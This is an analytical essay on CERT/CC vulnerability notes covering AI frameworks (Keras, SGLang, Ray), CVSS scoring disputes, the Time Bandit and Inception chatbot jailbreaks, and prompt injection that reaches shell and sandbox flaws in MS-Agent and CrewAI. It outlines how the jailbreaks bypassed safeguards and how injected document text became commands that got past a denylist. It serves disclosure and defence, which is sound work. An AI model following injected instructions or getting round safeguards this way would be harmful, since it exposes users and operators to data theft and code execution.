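### Keras: a note published over Google's objection

Google made roughly that reply. CERT/CC notified Google on 10 January 2024 and published VU#253266 (CVE-2024-3660), *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024), on 16 April, 97 days later. The note warns that an attacker could add code to a popular model and redistribute it, and that the code would run with the permissions of the application that loaded the model.

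Google had already warned developers on TensorFlow's security page that models are practically programs, and that using an untrusted one amounts to running untrusted code. It considered this sufficient. CERT/CC replied that its definition of a vulnerability distinguishes explicit policy, such as the security page, from implicit policy. Many newcomers were by then downloading ready-made models from public hubs, and CERT/CC thought they might well assume that a model loaded with a trusted library would only compute predictions. It asked framework developers to bring the written policy and the software into line with what users assume.

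I find CERT/CC's argument the better one, 

because a warning on a security page protects only the people who read it. It also mattered that a safer version existed. From version 2.13, Keras refuses by default to load a Lambda layer from a file in its newest format. CERT/CC explained in an addendum that it wanted a CVE ID on the issue so that users would have a reason to upgrade. Google did not have to write anything new for the note to be useful.

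The fix was incomplete. CERT/CC says Keras does not run the check on models saved in its older formats, so upgrading protects only people who also stop loading old files. In August 2024 the security firm Oligo described a way to bypass the fix, according to The Hacker News' *Meta's Llama Framework Flaw Exposes AI Systems to Remote Code Execution Risks* (2025).

The note lists only one vendor, Google, and marks it "Not Affected", with Google's reasoning in an addendum below the entry. Microsoft got the same label for its "by design" answer on LeftoverLocals.

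### SGLang: fourteen flaws in five notes

SGLang runs models such as Qwen and DeepSeek for research labs and companies, and many of its security problems began in other projects' code. Programs like SGLang consist of several processes that exchange messages, often through a library called ZeroMQ. Meta's Llama framework unpickled whatever arrived on such a connection, and similar code appeared in several other projects. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs Exposing Meta, Nvidia, and Microsoft Inference Frameworks* (2025) reports that Oligo found direct copying in at least a few cases, and that a file in SGLang includes a credit to vLLM. Meta fixed its version 16 days after the flaw was reported by switching to JSON, a format that holds only data. NVIDIA and Modular also fixed theirs, but SGLang's fixes were incomplete.

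Igor Stepansky of Orca Security found more flaws of the same kind on 4 February 2026. He reported them that day to CERT/CC and, through GitHub's advisory system, to the maintainers. According to Orca's timeline, CERT/CC opened a case on 9 February, invited the maintainers into it, and set publication for 26 March, 45 days later. It wrote to the maintainers directly on 17 February, and by 23 February it was planning to ask CISA for help. The maintainers did not reply.

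In early March Christopher Cullen, the CERT/CC analyst on the case, wrote a patch himself, and the project received it through another GitHub advisory. The patch restricted the vulnerable connection to programs on the same machine and replaced pickle with msgpack, a data-only format, but kept pickle as a fallback for older components. Orca pointed out that an attacker could deliberately trigger the fallback, so most of the protection came from restricting the connection. Cullen also found a third flaw, in a debugging script. CERT/CC published on 12 March, two weeks ahead of schedule and a day after Orca's account.

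Four more notes followed. The table gives all fourteen flaws, eleven of which belong to the notes from April onwards.

| Note (2026) | CVE ID | Type of flaw | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| VU#665416, 12 March | CVE-2026-3059 | Unpickles network messages in the image and video module | Anyone who can reach the port can run code |
| | CVE-2026-3060 | Unpickles network messages in the module that hands encoding to other processes | Anyone who can reach the port can run code |
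| | CVE-2026-3989 | Debugging script unpickles crash records | Code runs when an operator opens a planted file |
| VU#915947, 20 April | CVE-2026-5760 | Processes chat templates without a sandbox | Code in a model file runs when a reranking request arrives |
| VU#777338, 18 May | CVE-2026-7301 | Unpickles messages in the image and video scheduler | Anyone who can reach the port can run code |
| | CVE-2026-7302 | Accepts upload names that point outside the upload folder | Attacker writes files wherever the server can |
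| | CVE-2026-7304 | Unpickles a function that the client sends | Attacker runs code, if the operator enabled the option |
| VU#326070, 16 July | CVE-2026-14890 | Unpickles network messages in the expert-parallel backup system | Attacker runs code, if the operator enabled the system |
| VU#281278, 30 July | CVE-2026-15969 | Filter on pickled model add-ons has gaps | Attacker runs code without logging in |
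| | CVE-2026-15971 | Sandbox escape in an optional data-dumping feature | Code runs on inference requests |
| | CVE-2026-15974 | Fetches any address given as an image link | Attacker reads local files and reaches internal services |
| | CVE-2026-15976 | Falls back to unpickling some weight files | Code from a Hugging Face repository can run |
| | CVE-2026-15977 | Information page returns API keys and key-file details | Credentials leak in one configuration |
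| | CVE-2026-15978 | Weight-transfer functions work without a login when no API key is set | Attacker copies the model's weights |

Eight of the fourteen stem from the use of pickle or of dill, a module that extends it. Orca counted more than 20 places where SGLang calls pickle's loading function. Five people reported the flaws in the five notes, and CERT/CC followed its practice of issuing one publication per report. This gives each instance a name, but a long series of notes is an inefficient way to describe the same habit when the one remedy is to stop using pickle.

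### What CERT/CC published in place of a patch

CERT/CC recorded "no response" from the maintainers in its April and May notes and again on 16 July, and on 30 July it called its coordination attempts "unsuccessful". Its timing in May was close to routine. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) lists the project as notified on 2 April and the note as published on 18 May, 46 days later. Alon Shakevsky's firm, Antiproof, had already written to the maintainers on 10 March.

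Because it had no patch to recommend, CERT/CC mostly advised operators to keep SGLang off untrusted networks and separate it from other systems. In July it also recommended disabling unused functions and using a setting that turns off pickle for some internal messages. This advice is sound for flaws that an attacker exploits by sending a message to an open port, but it helps much less with a poisoned file. A server behind a firewall will still run the code in a malicious chat template when one of its own users sends a reranking request. For that flaw, CERT/CC recommended changing the source code to replace the ordinary Jinja2 environment with the sandboxed one, which operators would have had to do themselves.

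A silent vendor also leaves facts unsettled, even ones its maintainers could easily confirm. CERT/CC stated that the scheduler in CVE-2026-7301 accepts connections from any network by default. Antiproof, which found the flaw, reports that the default is to accept only local connections, but that every serving example in SGLang's installation guide turns on the open setting. The disagreement doesn't affect operators who copied those examples, but those who kept the default are exposed to other networks only if CERT/CC is right.

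The silence also leaves gaps in the machine-readable notes. SGLang's status in the 16 July note is "Unknown", which CERT/CC's file format cannot record, so the product lists in the files for that note and the 30 July note are empty. The LeftoverLocals file was missing Qualcomm, but these two files give a program nothing to compare with a company's software.

### The fixes that came later

On 7 April, less than four weeks after publishing its March note, CERT/CC revised it to add that version 0.5.10 fixed all three flaws. According to Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760*, the project merged a fix for the template flaw on 29 April, nine days after CERT/CC's note on it, and released the fix in version 0.5.11. The fix was the sandbox that CERT/CC had recommended. CERT/CC updated the CVE record with a link to the fix the same day, but it has not corrected the statement in its note, last revised on 27 April,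 that there is no patch. The CVE record is therefore the better place to check whether a fix exists.

Twice, SGLang's maintainers ignored private messages about a flaw, then fixed it soon after it was made public. This is weak evidence that publication prompted the fixes, since they might already have been under way, but it fits the usual justification for publishing without a vendor's agreement.

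SGLang's record on later flaws is worse. releasealert.dev lists the three from May as affecting versions up to 0.5.12, so the release that fixed the templates did not fix them. Wiz shows no fix for five of the six flaws of 30 July. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) credits the maintainers with starting to replace pickle with msgpack throughout the code, but adds that pickle was still on by default for internal messages. Replacing it would do more good than another round of single fixes, but will take longer. Orca noted that different teams maintain different parts of SGLang, so repairs may arrive at different times.

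In November 2026 an attacker used an SGLang flaw to break into NEAR AI, a company that sells AI services with a confidential mode. NEAR AI (2026) reported that the attacker ran code on one inference server, reached other systems from there, and took account details of about 100 users and the chat history, settings and logs of 18 AI agents. On 8 November the attacker could also have watched requests as the server processed them, including confidential ones. The confidential mode uses hardware that shields data from the machine's operator, but the company acknowledged that this did not protect against a bug in the software running inside the shield. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) does not give a CVE ID for the flaw, so the breach cannot be attributed to any of the unpatched SGLang flaws.

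### Is CVE-2026-5760 a 9.8?

The Hacker News reported a CVSS score of 9.8 out of 10 for the template flaw. CERT/CC assigned the CVE ID but did not score the flaw. The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026) shows that the score came from CISA, which adds scores and other data to records that lack them. CISA's vector rates the flaw as easy to exploit over the network, without an account or any action by a user. It lists the scope as unchanged and the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability as high.

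Since the scope is unchanged, the formula is simpler than the one for LeftoverLocals. The impact is

6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)^3) ≈ 5.873

and the exploitability is

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.887

The sum is 9.760, which rounds up to 9.8.

The doubtful value is UI:N, for no user interaction. CERT/CC's description of the attack includes the step in which the victim downloads and loads the malicious model. Until then the attacker's request does nothing. The CVSS 3.1 specification offers, as an example of required interaction, an exploit that works only while an administrator installs an application, and loading a model into a server is very like that. If an analyst accepts the comparison, the last weight falls from 0.85 to 0.62:

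8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 2.835

The sum is then 8.708, and the score is 8.8. This moves the flaw from "critical", which starts at 9.0, to "high".

A score of 8.8 seems about right for the template flaw. Its code runs when a request comes in over the network, so scoring it as a network attack is defensible. Orca gave the debugging-script flaw, in which an operator opens a planted crash record, a 7.8 by scoring it as local with user interaction required, and the same values would give the template flaw 7.8 too. The argument for 9.8 is that inference servers are meant to load models, but an operator still has to choose the attacker's model.

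CISA is not alone in this. Positive Technologies' *PT-2024-27091 · Google+1 · Tensorflow+1* (2024) scores the Keras flaw 9.8 and lists no user interaction, though there too someone has to load the file. The template flaw scores 6.5 in vLLM and 9.7 in llama_cpp_python. Meta's pickle bug got 6.3 in one assessment and 9.3 from the security firm Snyk.

The difference matters to an operator dealing with several SGLang flaws. CVE-2026-3059 also scores 9.8, which is justified wherever the vulnerable module is running, because an attacker needs to send only one message to an open port. Loading only models from known developers makes an operator fairly safe from the template flaw but does not protect against CVE-2026-3059.

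### Ray: a vendor who answered and declined

Ray's disputed flaw, CVE-2023-48022, can be exploited without a model file. Ray distributes jobs (programs to run) across a cluster of computers, and it accepted jobs without a login from anyone who could reach its interface. Researchers at the security firm Bishop Fox found the flaw in August 2023, according to Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022*. They warned that an attacker could access any data, scripts or files in a cluster and, where Ray ran in the cloud, obtain powerful account credentials, according to Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads*.

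Anyscale responded to five CVEs in Ray in November 2023 but did not fix this one, the lack of a login, arguing that Ray is meant to run other people's code. It placed the security boundary outside the cluster, so that anyone already inside may run whatever they like, and told users to keep untrusted machines out. On this view, the missing login doesn't let anyone do something they weren't supposed to be able to do, and Anyscale wrote that it was not "a vulnerability, or even a bug". TechTarget quoted the company calling it a "long-standing design decision".

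The position is coherent, but it depends on operators keeping Ray off the internet, and some did not. Wiz dates the first attacks to September 2023. Positive Technologies' *PT-2023-8933 · Anyscale · Anyscale Ray* describes attackers who submitted jobs to exposed clusters, used the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, set up ways to keep their access, extracted sensitive data, and spread automatically from one cluster to the next. In eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay Vulnerability*, Neil Carpenter of Orca Security suggested that if Ray was to have no login, it could at least have refused connections from outside its own part of the network by default. Cullen's patch for SGLang later did something very similar.

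NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* still labels the entry "Disputed" and includes the vendor's objection, but adds that customers can choose token authentication from version 2.52.0. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), a copy of the record last modified in October 2026, also records the dispute and gives a score of 9.8. The CVE system has kept both opinions on record for almost three years, which is useful to readers but doesn't oblige anyone to change the software.

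CERT/CC's triage table would not have helped much with Ray. Anyscale replied to the report, so an analyst would probably rate it "active", and a private report about one active supplier never gets beyond "track". The table records whether a supplier replies, but has no category for one that replies that it will change nothing. It fits SGLang's flaws much better, because each report was credible and concerned one product whose maintainers did not reply, and the usual outcome for such reports is "coordinate". For products with a single supplier, the table recommends coordination only when the supplier is silent, so CERT/CC should expect many of these cases to end without a patch.

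Nothing about the SGLang flaws themselves prevented a fix. They were in a named product, analysts could reproduce the attacks, and CERT/CC had written a patch for the first flaw. But only the maintainers could include it in a release, and CERT/CC cannot make them do so. In the meantime, CERT/CC advised SGLang's operators to keep the server away from untrusted networks. Anyscale had been giving Ray's operators the same advice.

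## Time Bandit and Inception: jailbreaks published as vulnerability notes

Keeping a server off untrusted networks does not prevent jailbreaks, because the attacker is an ordinary user of a public service. CERT/CC nevertheless published two notes on jailbreaks in 2025. *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (VU#733789, 30 January) describes "Time Bandit", a jailbreak of OpenAI's ChatGPT. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211, 25 April) describes two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several companies. The finder of the first called it "Inception". In each case, a user's prompts bypassed the chatbot's safeguards and produced answers on subjects such as weapons, drugs and malware.

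Christopher Cullen, the analyst who later wrote the SGLang patch, wrote both notes in the template CERT/CC uses for software. The companies have since moved these chatbots to newer models, so nobody can repeat the original tests on the public services.

### From the finder to the vendors

Dave Kuszmar, a freelance security researcher, discovered Time Bandit in November 2024. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, neither OpenAI nor several US authorities listened to him. SC Media reported that he went to VINCE after failing to reach OpenAI directly. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December and published 45 days later, its default interval.

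The second case involved more vendors and a less even timetable. The following is CERT/CC's vendor list for VU#667211 as of 29 April 2025.

| Vendor | Notified | Days before publication | Status, first jailbreak | Status, second jailbreak | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Not affected | Unknown | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
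| Meta | 18 March | 38 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Microsoft | No entry | | | | |

X had 17 days, which would be harsh for a company that had to build, test and ship a software patch but is less harsh for the owner of a hosted chatbot, who can add a filter overnight.

### The notes, field by field

| Field | Time Bandit (VU#733789) | The two jailbreaks in VU#667211 |
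|---|---|---|
| Product | ChatGPT-4o | Eight services for the first, seven for the second |
| Version | None | None |
| Test by CERT/CC | Repeated several times, successfully | None described |
| Severity | No score, no rating | No score; "low severity on their own" |
| Vendor status | OpenAI "Unknown" | Six vendors "Unknown"; DeepSeek split |
| CVE ID | None | None |
| Solution | "OpenAI has mitigated this vulnerability" | Vendors "have altered services" |

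"ChatGPT-4o" combines the name of an application, ChatGPT, with the name of a model, GPT-4o. This obscures which layer was at fault, the most useful fact a coordinator could record here. The same slip would matter little for a software bug. CERT/CC also gave no date for its test, although a date is the only version number a hosted chatbot has.

For the Time Bandit note, CERT/CC repeated the jailbreak several times in a row. Each time, ChatGPT removed the offending prompt, displayed a notice that it broke the usage policies, and then answered it anyway. A detector had flagged the prompt, but the application did not stop the answer. That failure looks more like an infrastructure bug, since a developer could presumably make the application cancel an answer when the detector fires, without retraining the model. CERT/CC did not separate the application's failure from the model's behaviour. It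 split the note into two vulnerabilities according to whether the attacker starts with direct prompts, which needed no login, or with ChatGPT's search function, which did.

CERT/CC did not describe any test of its own in VU#667211. It reported that almost the same wording worked on all the services, but did not give the number of attempts, the success rate, or the dates.

No severity score appears in either note, but that has little to do with jailbreaks. CERT/CC left the scoring fields empty for LeftoverLocals too, and the CVSS column is blank for every note of autumn 2026 in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Notes Database*. Trying to fill it in is still informative. Suppose an analyst using CVSS 3.1 rates a jailbreak as a network attack that needs no special conditions, no account and no victim's click. The exploitability is then 3.887, the same as CISA gave SGLang's template flaw. The result depends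 on what the analyst thinks the attack harms. If the analyst counts the bypassed safeguard as a low loss of integrity, which has a weight of 0.22, the impact is

6.42 × 0.22 ≈ 1.412

and the total of 5.299 rounds up to 5.3, or "medium". An analyst who thinks the model's randomness makes the attack unreliable could rate the complexity high, which lowers the exploitability to 2.221 and the score to 3.7, or "low". A third analyst could point out that the attacker has read nobody's data, altered nobody's files and stopped nothing from running. The impact is then zero, and CVSS gives a score of 0.0 whatever the other values are. CERT/CC's phrase "low severity" fits the second reading, but it did not say how it arrived at the phrase.

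CERT/CC's data records for Time Bandit and for *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211) list no CVE IDs. CERT/CC could have assigned IDs itself, as it did for SGLang. It did not say why it didn't, but one reason may be that the CVE rules exclude most detector bypasses. The rules also call for separate IDs where products share no code, which might have meant fifteen IDs for VU#667211 (eight services for one jailbreak and seven for the other). A jailbreak can therefore meet CERT/CC's broad definition of a vulnerability and get a VU number without having an entry in the CVE system.

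### Where VU#667211 contradicts itself

CERT/CC names DeepSeek among the services that both jailbreaks affect, but further down the same page it lists DeepSeek's status for the first jailbreak as "Not Affected". It does not explain the conflict or say which entry is correct.

The sentence about the solution has a similar problem. CERT/CC wrote that various affected vendors had provided statements and had changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. The vendor section prints one statement, from DeepSeek, which promises to keep improving its model's protections but mentions no change already made. The other six entries have the standard line that CERT/CC has received no statement. Vendors may well have written to CERT/CC privately, or asked it not to print what they sent. But readers have only CERT/CC's word that any vendor made a fix, and they can't tell which ones did.

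The Time Bandit note has a milder version of the same fault. CERT/CC quotes an OpenAI spokesperson under "Solution" but then records, under OpenAI's name, that it has received no statement. The quotation is also weaker than the sentence it supports, because the spokesperson thanks the finder and describes constant work on making models safer but never mentions Time Bandit or claims that it no longer works.

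Smaller errors suggest that CERT/CC prepared the second note in a hurry. Both lists of affected services indent Microsoft's Copilot beneath Anthropic's Claude, as though Anthropic made it, and the vendor section omits Microsoft. The note also spells Kuszmar's surname differently from the January note.

In the machine-readable version, the DeepSeek conflict becomes a plain error. The six vendors marked "Unknown" drop out, as the SGLang project did in two of its notes. The CERT/CC file then lists a single product line, DeepSeek's, with the status "not affected". A program reading the file would find two jailbreaks, one marked as not affecting DeepSeek, and no product listed as affected by either.

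### DeepSeek's objection

DeepSeek's short reply is the only place in either note where a vendor argues about what a jailbreak is. The finder's example had apparently included output that looked like the chatbot's "internal parameters" and "system prompt", the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. DeepSeek investigated and concluded that the model had made up this output. The company reasoned that, since nothing real had leaked, the report described a traditional jailbreak, in which a particular context gets around security restrictions, "rather than an architectural-level vulnerability".

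Only DeepSeek can settle the claim that its model invented the text rather than leaking it, because only DeepSeek knows what its system prompt contains. An outsider could ask for the text many times, and if it stayed the same, that would be a reason to suspect it was genuine. The claim is plausible, since language models often invent such details on request. It also matters for triage, because a real leak would have harmed confidentiality and made the case look more like an ordinary vulnerability.

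But the published note reports that the safeguards failed, which DeepSeek acknowledges, and does not allege a leak. The company's argument therefore supports a status of "affected, but we do not consider this a vulnerability". CERT/CC's format has no such status, so DeepSeek's was recorded as "Not Affected", as Google's had been when it objected over Keras.

DeepSeek does not define "architectural". If it means a defect in the design of DeepSeek's own software, the company is probably right, as nobody has pointed to one. But the same wording worked on chatbots from eight companies. These companies wrote their software separately, so a shared weakness suggests a common cause in how they all train models to refuse requests, or in the data they train on. Such a cause is architectural in an ordinary sense, although it isn't specific to DeepSeek and DeepSeek may not know how to remove it. CERT/CC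 called it "a systemic weakness", nearly the opposite of DeepSeek's view, and published both descriptions without comment.

### What "mitigated" means, and why a reader cannot check it

An operator could install SGLang 0.5.10, read the changed code and see that the server no longer unpickled untrusted messages. For a chatbot, "mitigated" could mean a new filter, further training or a replacement model. CERT/CC did not specify which of these OpenAI or the other vendors had used, and may not have known.

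The choice matters to anyone who uses the model outside ChatGPT. A filter inside ChatGPT would not necessarily protect a company that sends its own requests to the underlying model. In November 2025, ten months after OpenAI had supposedly dealt with Time Bandit, the voice-agent company Retell AI was still building on GPT-4o, according to another CERT/CC note, *Lack of Sufficient Guardrails Lead to Excessive Agency* (Kriplani, 2025). Retell could not have learned from the Time Bandit note whether it had the fix.

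Suppose a reader tries the jailbreak and the chatbot refuses. This is weaker evidence than it seems. If a jailbreak still works one time in ten, the chance of seeing ten refusals in a row is

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

so about a third of careful readers who made ten attempts would wrongly conclude that the company had fixed it. It takes 29 refusals in a row to bring that chance below 5%. After 100 refusals a reader could be fairly confident that the success rate is under about 3%, but only for that exact wording, on that day, with that account. The next day the company can change the model without notice, in either direction.

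CERT/CC was better placed than its readers to test OpenAI's change. It had the finders' prompts and had already reproduced Time Bandit several times, so it could have rerun the prompts after the change and published the date and the numbers of attempts and successes, without the prompts. Testing reworded prompts would have shown whether the change did more than block one phrase. Neither note reports a second test. CERT/CC revised both notes on 27 July 2026, according to its *Vulnerability Notes Database* listing, but the Time Bandit text is the same as in January 2025 and still uses the present tense in "ChatGPT-4o contains".

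### Low severity alone, more serious together

CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks in VU#667211 as individually low in severity but argued that their systemic nature increases the risk. It also warned that attackers can hide their activity by working through a legitimate chatbot.

One jailbreak might rate low because it gives one user some text, and the harm depends on whether the text is correct, whether the user could have found it elsewhere, and what the user does with it. CERT/CC did not explain why a jailbreak that works across companies would be more serious. The most likely reason is that an attacker blocked by one company can use the same prompt on another's model, so no single company's fix stops the method.

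The number of services a jailbreak affects is a good reason to involve a coordinator, but less clearly a reason to assign a higher severity. When a GPU flaw affects four makers instead of one, more people are exposed, because each maker's customers are potential victims. A jailbreak's victims are third parties, such as the people who receive phishing emails, and an attacker needs only one working chatbot to write those emails. Seven more chatbots give the attacker little besides a backup. The number of services affects the repair far more than the harm, since all eight companies have to act before the method stops being useful. A ninth company that trains its model in a similar way may have the same weakness without ever hearing from CERT/CC.

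### Running the cases through triage

The table gives the SSVC values that the record supports for the time when each report arrived.

| Decision point | Time Bandit, December 2024 | VU#667211, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Report public | No | No |
| Supplier contacted | Yes | **Cannot be set**: no record of whether the finders wrote to the companies first |
| Report credibility | Credible | Credible |
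| Supplier cardinality | One | Multiple |
| Supplier engagement | Unresponsive | **Cannot be set**: companies may differ, and there is one value for all |
| Utility | **Cannot be set** | **Cannot be set** |
| Public safety impact | **Cannot be set** | **Cannot be set** |

Utility is hard to score. A script can send jailbreak prompts, so the attack is easy to automate, but a successful jailbreak doesn't give the attacker control of a server full of records or even a single laptop. "Diffuse" value is the closer fit, which would make the exploit "efficient". Safety impact is also unclear, because CERT/CC's phrase "low severity" suggests minimal impact, but its mention of instructions for making weapons suggests significant impact.

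These gaps hardly matter for Time Bandit because the supplier was silent. With a silent supplier, every combination of the two missing values leads to "coordinate" except one, which leads to "track". But if OpenAI had answered Kuszmar's first messages, the report would have involved one active supplier, a case the table never takes beyond "track". CERT/CC would then probably have published nothing, even though the jailbreak would have been just as dangerous.

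The outcome for VU#667211 depends on the missing values. If the exploit is rated "efficient", the table gives "coordinate" only if the finders had already written to the companies and the analyst counts the companies as unresponsive. CERT/CC coordinated, but two analysts who followed the table in good faith could have disagreed with that decision and with each other.

### What publication achieved

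The Time Bandit note served some of the purposes of coordination. After OpenAI had ignored the finder, a neutral party repeated his test, publicly confirmed the result and named the company, and OpenAI then responded. VU#667211 brought seven companies into one case, which was fairly easy because only a handful of companies run the popular chatbots. It is also a dated public record that similar prompts worked across the industry, but without success rates researchers can do little more than cite it.

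Readers got much less. A vulnerability note normally tells someone to install an update or close a port, but chatbot users had nothing to install and were not the ones at risk. Companies that build products on these models might have used advice, such as putting their own filter on the model's answers, but CERT/CC gave them none. Both notes also outline how the jailbreaks work. Publishing that much about an ordinary bug helps defenders check their own systems, which is a large part of the case for disclosure, but for a jailbreak it mainly helps people who want to try it. The safety of publishing then depends on a fix that nobody outside the vendors has verified. A public record may still have been justified for Time Bandit, where private messages had failed. The case for VU#667211 is weaker, because its new finding was a pattern across the industry, which a short study with numbers would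 have documented better than an advisory.

CERT/CC seems to have published few notes like these since. The closest is Kriplani's note of November 2025 on Retell AI, whose voice agents could make convincing phishing calls because the company had put too few limits on them. CERT/CC notified Retell on 29 August and four similar companies in late September, and none of the five sent a statement. This note does advise developers to restrict what an agent can do and to require a person to approve risky or high-volume tasks. In its data file, CERT/CC assigns no CVE ID and describes the problems as a "system prompt design flaw" and a "business logic error", terms that place them in the application and not in the model.

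None of the 2026 titles in CERT/CC's database, which cover most of the period from January to late October, is about model behaviour alone. The AI products listed have familiar kinds of flaw, such as MLflow's handling of pickle files and missing authorisation checks in the chat program Kotaemon, both covered in September notes. The closest spring notes concern two agent frameworks, MS-Agent and CrewAI, and their titles refer to unsanitised commands and remote code execution. The absence of notes on model behaviour alone may reflect a change of policy, or finders may be reporting jailbreaks to the separate programmes that some vendors run for safeguard bypasses.

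## MS-Agent and CrewAI: software flaws reached through prompt injection

In CERT/CC's 2026 notes, model behaviour appears as a way to reach software flaws. Two notes from March concern agent frameworks, which are libraries for building programs in which a language model works through a task by calling tools. MS-Agent comes from ModelScope, a Chinese platform for sharing models. CrewAI, from a company of the same name, lets several agents work together on one job. In both cases the attacker starts with prompt injection, and ordinary bugs in the framework then cause the harm, so both are mixed reports.

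### MS-Agent: a shell behind a list of forbidden patterns

MS-Agent has a Shell tool that lets the model run commands on the operating system. CERT/CC's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) describes an attack in which a user asks the agent to summarise a document or analyse code that contains an attacker's instructions. The model turns those instructions into a command and passes it to the Shell tool. The check_safe() function compares the command with a list of forbidden patterns, but an attacker can get past the default list. The command then runs with the permissions of the MS-Agent process.

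Itamar Yochpaz reported the flaw. CERT/CC notified ModelScope on 15 January 2026, got no answer, and published VU#431821 on 2 March, 46 days later. It assigned the flaw CVE-2026-2256. GCVE, a vulnerability database run by the Luxembourg CSIRT CIRCL, has a copy of the record, *Command injection vulnerability in ModelScope's ms-agent* (2026), which lists every version up to 1.6.0rc1 as affected and names no fixed version.

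The patterns are regular expressions, which match sequences of characters. check_safe() applies them before the shell processes the command. The shell then strips quotation marks, replaces variables with their values, and can decode a piece of text and run the result, so the same action can be written in countless ways. The list would have to cover every way of writing every harmful action, and an attacker needs only one that it misses. CERT/CC calls this kind of filtering "inherently fragile".

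Blocking every command that is dangerous by itself would not be enough, because harmless commands can do harm in combination. An agent may have good reasons to read files and to send web requests, but together these are enough to send a secret off the machine.

CERT/CC advises replacing the list with a strict allowlist, which names the commands the agent may run and blocks the rest. If a harmless command is left off, it fails and a user complains, so the omission is found without an attack. But an agent meant for open-ended programming work needs a long allowlist, and some entries, such as a Python interpreter, can do almost anything. CERT/CC also advises running such agents in a sandbox or with minimal permissions, which is more dependable because it limits what a command can reach however the attacker words it.

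### Why CERT/CC called it command injection

Command injection happens when software builds a command from outside input without neutralising the parts that change what the command does. In MS-Agent, that input first passes through a language model. CERT/CC treats the model's output as "prompt-derived input" that is still untrusted, and attributes the flaw to the software not checking it properly before execution.

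CERT/CC does not argue for this choice, but there are good reasons for it. ModelScope can change the Shell tool, but no ModelScope release can stop every model from following injected text, and CERT/CC's note doesn't name a model. The flaw is also easy to test because an analyst can pass a command directly to check_safe(), without a model, and get the same result every time. This avoids the replication problem that jailbreaks have. The severity also comes from the shell, since the same injected text in a chatbot without tools would produce only text.

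The author of a tool that runs commands for a model should assume that some of those commands will be hostile, since models are known to follow injected text. People who write web forms have long had to assume the same about what visitors type. The tool's author should plan for this even though the attack would have failed if the model had ignored the attacker's text in the document.

The weakness types in the record also describe a software flaw. CERT/CC chose CWE-94, code injection. CISA added CWE-77, command injection, which fits CERT/CC's own description better. Neither used CWE-1427, the catalogue's entry for prompt injection. The record covers the model's role only in the description, which mentions prompt-derived input, and in two links, one to Yochpaz's article and one to research by the security firm HiddenLayer on prompt injection against Anthropic's Claude Computer Use.

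CERT/CC assigned the ID months before the current CVE rules took effect. Those rules exclude most detector bypasses, and check_safe() is a detector, so a similar report could now be harder to file. It would probably still qualify under the exception for fundamentally ineffective techniques, since CERT/CC's criticism of denylists comes close to calling them that. Finders would still do better to describe the flaw first as untrusted text that reaches a shell, as CERT/CC did in its overview, and then mention the gap in the filter.

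CISA scored the flaw 6.5, with a low impact on confidentiality and integrity and none on availability. The availability rating is hard to reconcile with arbitrary command execution, since an attacker who can run any command can at least shut the agent down. Rating all three impacts high would give 9.8, or 8.8 if the analyst counts the user's request to read the document as user interaction.

### CrewAI: one way in, four flaws

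Yarden Porat of the security firm Cyata found four flaws in CrewAI. CERT/CC notified the company on 5 January 2026 and 84 days later, on 30 March, published VU#221883, *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026).

Two of the flaws involve CrewAI's Code Interpreter tool, which runs Python code that the model writes. The tool normally runs the code in an isolated Docker container, but if Docker is unavailable, it uses SandboxPython, a restricted Python environment that blocks certain modules. The other flaws are in the RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) search tools, which look up documents for the model, and the JSON loader, which reads data files for it.

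| CVE ID | Component | Faulty default or missing check | Consequence | CrewAI's answer in March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-2275 | SandboxPython | The list of blocked modules omits ctypes, which lets Python call C functions directly | Code escapes the sandbox | Accepted the flaw and promised to block ctypes and related modules |
| CVE-2026-2287 | The Code Interpreter's check for Docker | The tool carries on in the sandbox when Docker is not running | Code runs without the isolation the operator expected | Defended the fallback as documented, but was considering an option to refuse and clearer warnings |
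| CVE-2026-2286 | RAG search tools | No check on the addresses they fetch | Server-side request forgery (SSRF): the server fetches internal pages that the attacker could not reach | None |
| CVE-2026-2285 | JSON loader | No check on file paths | Attacker reads files on the server | None |

CVE-2026-2275 in CrewAI and the MS-Agent flaw both result from an incomplete blocklist. CrewAI first planned to add the missing entries.

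CrewAI disputed part of CVE-2026-2287, replying that the tool checks for Docker at the start of each execution. Its documentation does warn that code will run in the sandbox without Docker. Google gave a similar answer about Keras. But CrewAI also conceded that users may expect Docker's isolation throughout, and that a silent fallback could leave their code less isolated than they thought. This concession matters because operators will wrongly rely on a safeguard that disappears when Docker stops.

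The two sandbox flaws involve almost the same event, but they should have separate IDs because fixing one would not fix the other. Blocking ctypes would leave the fallback in place, and refusing to run without Docker would leave the sandbox just as weak for any other use.

CERT/CC's account of how the flaws relate is less convincing. It attributes three of them to improper default settings, which fits the Docker fallback but not a missing check on an address or a path. It also presents the Code Interpreter as the way to reach the other flaws. SecurityWeek's *CrewAI Vulnerabilities Expose Devices to Hacking* went further and called all four dependent on it. But neither CVE-2026-2285 nor CVE-2026-2286, as described, seems to require the Code Interpreter. If an agent has a JSON loader, injected text can presumably make it load the wrong file. An operator who followed CERT/CC's advice to remove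 the Code Interpreter and turn off code execution may therefore still have had these two flaws, with only general advice about untrusted input for dealing with them.
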